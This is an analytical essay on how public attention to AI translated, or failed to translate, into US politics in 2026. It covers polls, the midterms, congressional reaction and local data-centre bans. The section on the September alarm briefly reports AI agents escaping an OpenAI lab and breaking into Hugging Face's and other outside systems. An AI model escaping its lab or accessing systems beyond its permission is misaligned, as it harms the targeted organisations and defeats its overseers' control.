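In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Legislation on cleaning up oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. Public outrage ended the deadlock, and in August 1990 the Oil Pollution Act gave oil companies and the federal government more responsibility for clean-ups. Environmental groups had been warning about the oil industry in Alaska for years, so they were ready to use the spill as evidence.

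Ten years earlier, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had partly melted down. The accident was famous and frightening, but Birkland found it had less concrete results. Its effects were intangible, and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

The spill produced pictures of ruined coastline, but it also happened when Congress was less divided and after fourteen years of work on legislation. Two cases aren't enough to show whether the visible damage or one of the other differences mattered most. I suspect the earlier work mattered a great deal, because seventeen months is quick for a major law but very long for a news story.

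A campaign over genetically modified maize shows how little an event can achieve even when organised campaigners back it. In 2000 a coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert suspected that StarLink, a variety approved only for animal feed, was getting into human food. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes how the coalition had taco shells tested, found StarLink in them and took the results to a *Washington Post* reporter. Food companies recalled millions of boxes. By December journalists could also report that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about the contamination since 1997.

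Press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record, but regulators made small changes at most, and public concern stayed minimal. The timing was bad for campaigners because the story competed with a very close presidential election and then with the disputed vote count in Florida. Even record coverage of one issue can be a small share of the news. Newspapers also assigned the story mainly to business and science reporters, who covered it as a matter of industry and regulation rather than as a political scandal.

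If an AI system came close to causing mass harm, the incident might resemble Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*, because it would be frightening but leave little damage to photograph.

### Where Downs's account falls short

Downs gave no lengths for the stages of his issue-attention cycle, so almost any rise and fall in attention fits it. Simonpoli applies it to the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, Europe's migrant crisis of 2015 and the invasion of Ukraine. The cycle fits these cases reasonably well, but choosing issues that have already faded can't show whether attention usually fades.

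Nisbet and Huge report that researchers have also criticized Downs for not explaining what drives the cycle and for overlooking competition between issues. The second criticism is a little harsh, since he did say that new problems displace old ones. But the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk took the idea further in 1988, arguing that newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas can each handle only a limited number of problems at once, so an issue's chances of getting attention depend heavily on what else is happening.

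Issues can also help one another. People who worry about jobs may keep AI in the news for people who worry about catastrophe, although concern about jobs could also crowd out concern about catastrophe. Attention doesn't always fall back, either. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that media coverage of climate change rose and fell in cycles, but that coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and stayed up.

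Downs's own example was the environment. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviews the polls up to 1977. In 1965, 17% of Americans picked reducing air and water pollution, from a list of ten national problems, as one of the three that most deserved government attention. In 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53% did. After that, few people mentioned pollution when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems themselves, much as Downs would have expected.

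But people still cared. The share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, even though most people thought the country was making progress. In 1977, after billions of dollars of new spending, 47% said government was spending too little on the environment and 11% said too much. Support was weaker when a question brought in jobs. In that case, 42% put industrial production and jobs first, 29% put cutting pollution first, and 18% said both mattered. Public attention had collapsed but people still wanted the environment protected, so a politician could safely ignore the issue for a while, though dismantling the new laws would have been risky.

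Downs emphasised boredom and discouragement, but attention can also fade because government has done something useful, which would fit the thermostatic model. In 2005 Johnson and colleagues found some support for this in American states, where public concern fell when environmental policy came with real reductions in water pollution.

### What makes a surge count

Suppose that 40% of people are following an issue after a scare, that this share halves every three months, and that legislators will act only while it is at least 15%. Legislators would have a little over four months to act. Doubling the initial share to 80% would add only three months. A bill that is ready to pass could get through in either case, but one that needs a year of drafting could not. Real attention doesn't decline this smoothly, but the example shows why advocates may gain more from having a proposal ready than from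 a bigger scare. The same reasoning applies to the alarm over AI in September 2026.

How long the effects of public attention last also depends on the form of the government's response. Hearings and speeches leave almost nothing behind, but a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, and a programme with continuing funding is similarly durable. An agency that needs new money every year has to keep finding supporters after the public has lost interest.

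Those supporters are easier to find for a retraining programme than for a body that tests frontier AI. Trainees, teachers and colleges would notice a cut to the programme and complain. The people a testing body protects will never know that they needed protecting, so it has to rely on scientists, officials and perhaps the companies that find its tests useful. Those companies may want a weaker body than the public would.

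Governments also have reason not to rush to use every surge of public attention. Peters and Hogwood point out that governments inevitably make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and often have to replace what they built. AI systems change faster than most laws, so an early AI agency may be worth having mainly because rebuilding an agency is easier than founding one after the public has stopped paying attention.

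## How much do voters care about AI?

Depending on the question, 0% to 56% of Americans treated AI as an important political issue in 2026. The low figures come from questions where people must choose a single issue, and the high ones from questions that name AI and ask how much it mattered, where people can call AI important along with every other issue.

The zero came from Gallup's open question in July. AI does little better when people can choose only one issue from a list. Navigator Research surveyed 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts on May 5–14 (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*, 2026). When asked which issue Congress should make its top priority, 1% chose AI and 15% chose government corruption. Navigator hadn't offered AI as an answer in the previous four surveys of the series, which go back to February 2025.

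More people name AI when they can pick five priorities. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that 16% of Americans included it in September, more than double the share in December 2025. If everyone used all five picks, AI would get only about 3% of all picks, so the question format probably explains most of the gap between 1% in May and 16% in September. The rise since December is better evidence that concern has grown.

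In two polls taken shortly before the midterms, few voters named data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, as the most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters for the most important issue in their vote, and 3% named data centres, which ranked 14th out of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and might have welcomed a low number, but the NBC poll found the same percentage.

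The highest figures come from surveys of people who voted on November 3, several of which *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects. In NBC's exit poll, 23% said AI and data centres were a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centres "crucial".

| Poll in 2026 | What it asked | Share for AI or data centres |
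|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | The country's most important problem, with no list | 0% |
| Navigator Research, May | One top priority for Congress, from a list | 1% |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October | The most important issue in your vote | 3% |
| Navigator Research, September | Five priorities, from a list | 16% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | How important AI data centres were | about 25% "crucial" |
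| NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

Some of these questions are about AI and some are about data centres. NBC's exit poll combined the two, so its 56% could include both voters worried about losing their jobs to AI and voters worried about a data centre being built nearby. All the polls are American and come from a year when dozens of towns were voting on data centres, so they can't show how much voters in other countries care.

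### Did AI decide votes in the midterms?

Brent Buchanan's figure of 1% came from a survey by his own firm, Cygnal. He announced it at a webinar a week after the election and called AI "literally the bottom option", which suggests that respondents chose from a list. That makes the result more striking, because more people usually pick an issue when pollsters offer it. Mills gives no sample size or exact wording, so the figure deserves less weight than one from a fully published poll, though it is close to the results of the other polls that asked for one issue.

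Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. A voter can choose a candidate because of grocery prices and still be pleased if that candidate goes after AI companies. The question about crackdowns is also easy to say yes to, because it assumes that Democrats should crack down on somebody and doesn't mention any downsides. The result shows that a party could attack AI companies without annoying many voters, but not that doing so would win many votes.

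Most voters were more concerned about issues other than AI. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for *The Receipts* and let them choose the five issues that most affected their vote for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living came first at 60%, followed by jobs and the economy at 39% and healthcare at 34%. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). PBS News reported on election night that the poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the gap between those two issues.

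In an NBC poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. An experiment in the TrueDot survey suggests that question wording helps explain this number. TrueDot split its sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote; 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote.

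With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, and this one was 24. Apparently, many people say an issue played some part when the wording of the question implies that it did. NBC's question is closer to the version that got 57%. If its result is inflated in the same proportion, about a third of voters actually took AI and data centres into account.

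In NBC's poll, 56% of respondents called AI a crucial or major factor, the lowest share among five issues. The figure was 90% for corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. The average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues, so most voters can call an issue important and still care more about others.

The fact that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted Democratic doesn't show that the issue moved votes between the parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) claims on that basis that opposition to data centres benefited Democratic candidates. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. Suppose the electorate is 40% Democrats, 25% independents and 35% Republicans, that everyone in a party votes for it, and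 that independents split evenly. Then 76% of voters oppose a local data centre, the same as in the poll. Democratic candidates win 59% of those opponents and 33% of everybody else, even though data centres changed nobody's vote.

Evidence from the campaigns is also hard to interpret. Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. This is plausible, and it would mean voters had changed what politicians said without deciding many races on the issue. But Democrats may also have chosen that message in districts where they were already struggling.

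### Which worries about AI are strongest?

Data centres attract the broadest and most intense opposition in these polls. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres near people's homes rose in both parties between January and July. The NBC and CBS exit polls both put opposition among midterm voters at 76%, but this may be one result reported twice, because American television networks have usually pooled their exit polling.

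People are more likely to oppose data centres closer to home. Lundry describes a Stockton University poll in which people in New Jersey split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centres in the country as a whole. But 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Asking about "your community" therefore exaggerates how many people want fewer data centres built overall, although Boudreau found that most Americans wanted construction slowed or halted.

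People who oppose a data centre often object for reasons other than AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about the facilities, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said harm from AI, 15% said strain on the power grid, and 13% said water use. Americans have also become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

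Supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement are more favourable to AI development than to having a data centre near their home. About 55% of them want companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favour a pause, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). The 55% aren't against regulation, since the option they chose has Congress working on it. Only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one.

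Still, fear of AI itself probably adds to the opposition. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. At the same webinar, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxiety about AI affects how people see the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing that AI had done, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. TrueDot found some of the same frustration, with more voters saying their vote was affected by politicians not listening (28%) than by the data centres themselves (23%).

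Voters' concerns about job loss, children's safety and catastrophe are much harder to rank. Navigator's list has a single entry for AI, so it can't separate them. Eight in ten adults want government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, but that doesn't show which they care about more. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they were afraid of training for careers that AI would eliminate, and Persily had heard similar fears from programmers at Stanford. Those conversations show that some people feel strongly about jobs, but not how many. A useful survey would put these harms and electricity bills on one list and ask people to choose among them.

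### Is concern about AI hidden in "the economy"?

Reason argues that the 3% in NBC's October poll understates how much data centres mattered, because voters mostly object to them over electricity prices, and someone who expects a data centre to raise her electricity bill may well tell a pollster that her main concern is the cost of living. Lundry says of the local votes that people can vote against a building they think will make their power more expensive, while they can't vote against grocery prices.

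Open-ended questions have the same problem. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults and asked the registered voters among them to name, in their own words, the issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss. Economic issues led by a wide margin, and many people mentioned prices. Government ethics and reform followed with 9%, immigration with 7% and healthcare with 5%. An answer like "my power bill" would naturally count as economic, even if the person who gave it blamed data centres.

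The share of voters who name the economy but mean AI could be large compared with AI's own score, but it is probably small compared with the economy's. If one in ten of the voters who named the economy in the AP Voter Poll really had AI or data centres in mind, that would add 4 points to AI's total, more than doubling NBC's 3% but still leaving AI far behind the economy. Most worry about prices has nothing to do with AI. Inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022, and Reason itself describes data centres as practically a non-issue as late as 2025.

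It is harder to tell how much of voters' worry about jobs comes from AI. In the Navigator survey of midterm voters, 47% of younger voters put jobs and the economy among their top five issues, compared with 27% of those over 65. Some of the younger voters may have been thinking of AI, but people looking for work have always had more reason to worry about jobs than retirees. Pollsters could find out by asking everyone who names jobs or prices what they think is causing the problem.

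The remedy voters want matters more to a politician than the label on their concern. A voter who is angry about her electricity bill might be satisfied if data centres paid for their own power, but that would not make frontier AI safer or help someone who had lost a job to it.

### Neither party has won voters' trust on AI

In September, Boudreau found that many Americans trust neither party to handle AI and data centres. After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power announced that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The figure came from an exit poll by the polling firm Hart Research. Both findings can be true, since Democrats would lead by 21 points if 45% of voters preferred them on the issue, 24% preferred the Republicans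 and 31% trusted neither.

Democratic voters are more united against data centres than Republican voters are. In the CNBC poll, 80% of Democrats opposed having a data centre nearby and 4% supported it. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 24% supported it. A Democratic candidate who opposes a data centre therefore risks offending fewer of their own voters than a Republican candidate does. But most Republicans in the CBS exit poll were also opposed, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

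Advocates have begun to use polls to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential race. Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states between October 26 and November 3, according to *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구* (박, 2026), a Korean account of an Axios story. Of these voters, 91% wanted the party's nominee to have a plan for AI, 88% wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 83% wanted the nominee to refuse campaign money from AI companies. Who Decides, a group that favours AI regulation, presented the results to party officials, strategists and unions on November 7. An organiser told Axios that participants left convinced that 2028 would be the "AI election".

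The poll may describe those voters accurately, but its headline results are all preferences. Few people would say a presidential candidate should have no plan for AI, just as few would say so about healthcare or housing. Likely primary voters are also more partisan and more interested in politics than the general public. Hart could test whether AI could decide the nomination by asking the same people to choose between a candidate with a strong AI plan and one they preferred on the cost of living.

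## Does public attention to AI move lawmakers?

When the public talks more about AI, members of Congress probably do too. There is much less evidence that this talk leads to laws. Over a few days in September 2026, dozens of members demanded action on AI, but a former employee of the AI company Anthropic had prompted their demands, and House leaders showed little interest in holding a vote.

### Who follows whom?

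In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected messages about AI posted on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019, including 4.9 million from the public with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 from members of Congress. He used keywords to identify those about AI's economic benefits, its ethical and social problems, and competition with China.

In his simplest test, he checked whether Congress posted more about AI in the weeks when the public did, after allowing for trends in both. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, congressional messages that week were 22.4% above their usual level. For messages about economic benefits, the figure was 20.2%. The links for ethics (13.1%) and competition (3.7%) were weak enough that they could be due to chance.

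The 535 voting members of Congress together usually posted fewer than seven messages a week about AI, so an increase of 22.4% amounts to only about one and a half more a week.

This test can't show whether the public influenced Congress or the reverse. The statistical evidence for a link was about equally strong in both directions. A similar rise in congressional messages went with only 2.4% more from the public, but that doesn't show the influence was one-way, because the groups posted such different amounts. The public was posting about 31,000 messages a week, while a couple of extra messages could raise Congress's total by a fifth. Schiff's second model is more useful because it tests whether one group's messages predict the other's over the next two weeks. Public messages predicted congressional ones but not the reverse, and they accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention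 to AI. The model includes *New York Times* coverage but leaves out elections and focusing events, either of which could have prompted both groups to post about AI.

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI's economic side, but his estimates are too imprecise to support this. The estimated effect was 0.46 extra messages a week for economic benefits and 0.26 for ethics. If the two estimates are independent, his published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.5 on the 0.20 difference, so the true effects could easily be equal.

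During those years, the share of Congress's AI messages that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the share of public messages rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress seem to have picked up most of their interest in ethics from somewhere other than the public, perhaps from researchers, campaigners or the press.

People who post about AI with a hashtag also don't represent voters well, and tweeting is about the easiest action a politician can take. The data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, when few people were discussing catastrophic AI risk.

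In *Who Leads?* (2019), Barberá, Casas and colleagues used software to sort every tweet that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 into topics, and kept 46 political issues. They compared members with four groups of Twitter users: supporters of each party, people who follow politics closely, and a random sample of Americans.

The table gives their estimates of what happens when one of these groups goes from ignoring an issue to giving it 10% of its attention for a day. The numbers are the extra attention from members of Congress, in percentage points, added up over the next 15 days.

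| Whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 2 |
| People who follow politics closely | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| The general public | 2 | 1.5 |

Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it, and followed their own supporters most. The differences between groups look modest, but the general public pays so little attention to politics that it rarely shifts by 10 points on anything. Members were slightly more responsive to the general public in 2014, an election year, which would fit a worry about losing votes. Barberá and colleagues call their results descriptive because something they didn't measure could be influencing everyone.

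Schiff found that the public does lead Congress on AI, and he presents this as contradicting their finding, but the two may not conflict. Someone who posted about AI with a hashtag in 2018 was probably more like people who follow politics closely than like a random American, and both studies suggest that Congress notices such people.

### Emailing legislators about AI

*Bottom Up?*, an analysis of 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, suggests that state legislators respond to local concerns and regional media as well as national debates. Studies like this one can't separate influence from coincidence as easily as an experiment can, because in an experiment the researchers decide who receives which message.

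Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some told a story, others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed ethics or technological competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

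The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended an online seminar for legislators. Compared with a plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. In both parties, ethics drew as much interest as competition. Legislators were more likely to respond if their state hadn't yet passed AI laws or if their legislature was well staffed.

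So legislators will look at material about AI's ethical problems when somebody sends it to them. This makes it less likely that they ignored the public's ethical worries on Twitter out of boredom with the subject. But these emails came from an organisation, not from constituents, so the experiment tests whether advocates can get a legislator's attention. A click also doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and it may have come from an assistant.

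### The alarm of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a lab at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI developer, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). Models from other companies had also got into outside systems during tests. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Several of his former colleagues publicly agreed.

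Members of Congress responded almost at once. On September 9 Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. By September 11 dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had demanded urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their ideas had little in common. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he wrote with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Moran called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent" policymaking.

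Some members weren't alarmed. One senior Democrat, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The same member still supported a new committee on AI, but for a reason unrelated to the scare, which was that it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject.

Members of Congress did return to existing bills. The most detailed was the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began as part of a 269-page draft that they released on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they introduced the rules for frontier AI as a separate bill on July 23,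 with five original cosponsors. The bill would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents.

The bill would also override (or "preempt") state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. One safety group had already complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

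It's harder to show that the alarm won over new supporters. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views, with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. That is probably the bill that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were writing with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If so, work on it began before the post. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). His aides said it built on a bill that he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

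### Why the House didn't vote

Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had come to a vote of the full House by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then had four working days left before a six-week recess for the election, and its Republican leaders controlled which bills reached the floor.

The Speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the warnings were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also feared that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium on AI development. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Several senators said that Republicans didn't discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's post.

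Johnson did plan a vote that week on a narrower bill about data centres, the part of the AI boom that annoyed voters most. That fits the idea that politicians respond to the issues that affect how people vote, though Republicans may just have found a narrow bill easier to agree on.

The alarm also reached Congress when concern was high but there was no agreed solution. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had arrived before the politics were ready. Roll Call found that no bill, including the FRONTIER Act, had a critical mass of support. Democrats expected to win seats in November, which gave them a reason to wait and write a law on their own terms in 2027. Republican leaders had a president who opposed regulation. Almost everyone in the House was about to face voters, so if members had thought they would lose their seats over inaction on AI, their leaders would probably have found time to act.

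### What happened after Democrats won Congress

After Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3, AI became an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men to ask for a "day-one plan" for regulation and suggest a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied within days, promising mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint House-Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

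Democratic senators were choosing the leader, so these promises show that Van Hollen thought some of his colleagues cared about AI, not that he was worried about voters in general.

Most of the proposals came before the election result. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had suggested a select committee by September 11, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one on September 29, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her principles for AI regulation on October 7, four weeks before the election. She wanted federal safety standards for frontier AI, continuous testing by government and outside groups, and mandatory reports of safety incidents. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks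 to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This is one of the clearer cases of a senior lawmaker asking for more in 2026 than she had before.

At the start of December, all this was still a plan for the next Congress. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly once that Congress met. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on December 4, still described prevention as an aim. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will die and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

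Winning both chambers wouldn't let Democrats pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hickenlooper expected his party to hold at most 56 seats, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If President Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Senate means 67 votes, including at least eleven Republicans. A select committee is much easier to create, because a chamber can set one up without the president. But it would only give the issue attention, and it may compete with the committees that write laws.

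### Was it voters, insiders or events?

The immediate trigger in September was an insider, Coxon. Reuters reported that lawmakers were responding to him, and that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The reaction was also too fast for voters to have changed their minds first. Luna posted a day after Coxon, before any pollster could have measured the effect of his post on the public.

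But other insiders had given similar warnings for years without causing a reaction like this. One difference in 2026 was that AI systems had recently broken into real companies' computers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited those incidents in asking for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. They wrote that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about what such systems could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The break-ins had already prompted some calls for regulation, but the larger reaction came only after Coxon's post. The incidents may have made the warning believable, and the warning gave members a reason to speak that week. With only one such episode, nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone.

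The same thing happened on a smaller scale in November. Axios reported that employees at the leading AI companies were alarmed about safety, and top Democrats responded by demanding new restrictions (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

Companies may have had their own reasons to encourage the alarm. OpenAI said on September 9 that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly, and that Congress could use existing laws instead. This financial motive could explain why a company would ask for regulation, but it doesn't fit Coxon very well, since he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left.

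Voters probably mattered more as a background condition. Concern about AI had grown over the previous year, so members had some reason to think that speaking up would be popular. Coxon also made his case publicly online rather than in a private meeting. A member who saw 100 million views might reasonably have guessed that some came from constituents, even though views don't count unique viewers and many came from abroad. No one has the evidence that would settle this, such as a comparison between senators who faced voters in November and those who didn't.

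After the election, politicians and campaigners talked about voters much more. Sanders said that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) cited NBC's exit poll to argue that the Senate should work in public. In 2023, Schumer had conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. The exit poll probably overstated how much voters cared, but it can still influence senators who believe it.

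Hickenlooper's letter reflects all of these influences. He mentions young people who can't start a career, families worried about energy bills, farmers short of water, and experts who warn of a catastrophe. He also wants Americans to see Democrats as the party they can trust on AI. Voters' worries helped him argue that the Senate should act, but most of his specific proposals seem to come from people who study AI risk: outside evaluation of models, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, rules to hold companies accountable, and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. None of the proposals is aimed at helping graduates find a first job.

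## What happened when voters turned against data centres?

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests over the data centres where AI models run, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require reviews of certain developments, including data centres.

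| What voters did | Measures | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Binding |
| Approved a ban with exceptions, or only on large data centres | 12 | Binding |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Binding |
| Approved zoning rules, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 | Binding |
| Approved a statement of opposition | 2 | Advisory |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 | Binding |
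| Rejected a statement of support | 7 | Advisory |

Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, for example, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the whole year, but voters had decided 47 by the end of election day. Opponents of development had won all six of the measures decided before that day.

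Only about 3% of voters had called data centres their most important issue that autumn, but this matters little on a ballot measure, where voters decide a single issue. Someone who cares more about grocery prices can vote against a data centre without compromising on prices. Opponents can therefore win even if most voters don't care much about data centres, as long as a few people care enough to get the question on the ballot.

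Those few people tend to organise where they expect to win, so the 41 contests aren't a fair sample of American towns. Still, the results fit the polls. Trapnell cites an October survey by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

### How one city won a veto

In Janesville, Wisconsin, a dispute over one project led to a binding rule within the year. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre on a former General Motors site, and opponents petitioned for a rule requiring the city's voters to approve the project first. The city council voted on the matter on February 9, 2026, and the question went on the November ballot, according to Ballotpedia.

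The measure passed. Any data centre on the site that costs more than $450 million now needs voters' approval, and the proposed one would cost nearly 18 times that. The project isn't cancelled, but the developer has to persuade the residents as well as the council.

Officials sometimes give way without a ballot measure. In Orangetown, New York, residents protested for months against a company's plan to expand its data centre. The town's planning board then voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of the plan, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

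### From town halls to state governments

Local governments acted first. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban data centre construction for a year, according to KBIA (2026). A year later, more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The law firm values blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion. Some delayed projects will still go ahead, so the projects stopped for good are probably worth much less.

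New York was the first state to impose a moratorium. On June 4 its legislature voted for a one-year halt to permits for data centres that use more than 20 megawatts, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that welcomed the vote, accused data centres of using too much fresh water, polluting the air, threatening jobs and raising electricity bills.

Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order on July 14 to allow time to write rules that would protect the environment and electricity customers, according to *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (King, 2026). The order covers only data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, so it is weaker than the bill. It doesn't cover the Orangetown expansion, which would use 15 megawatts, so that decision stays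 with the town's planning board.

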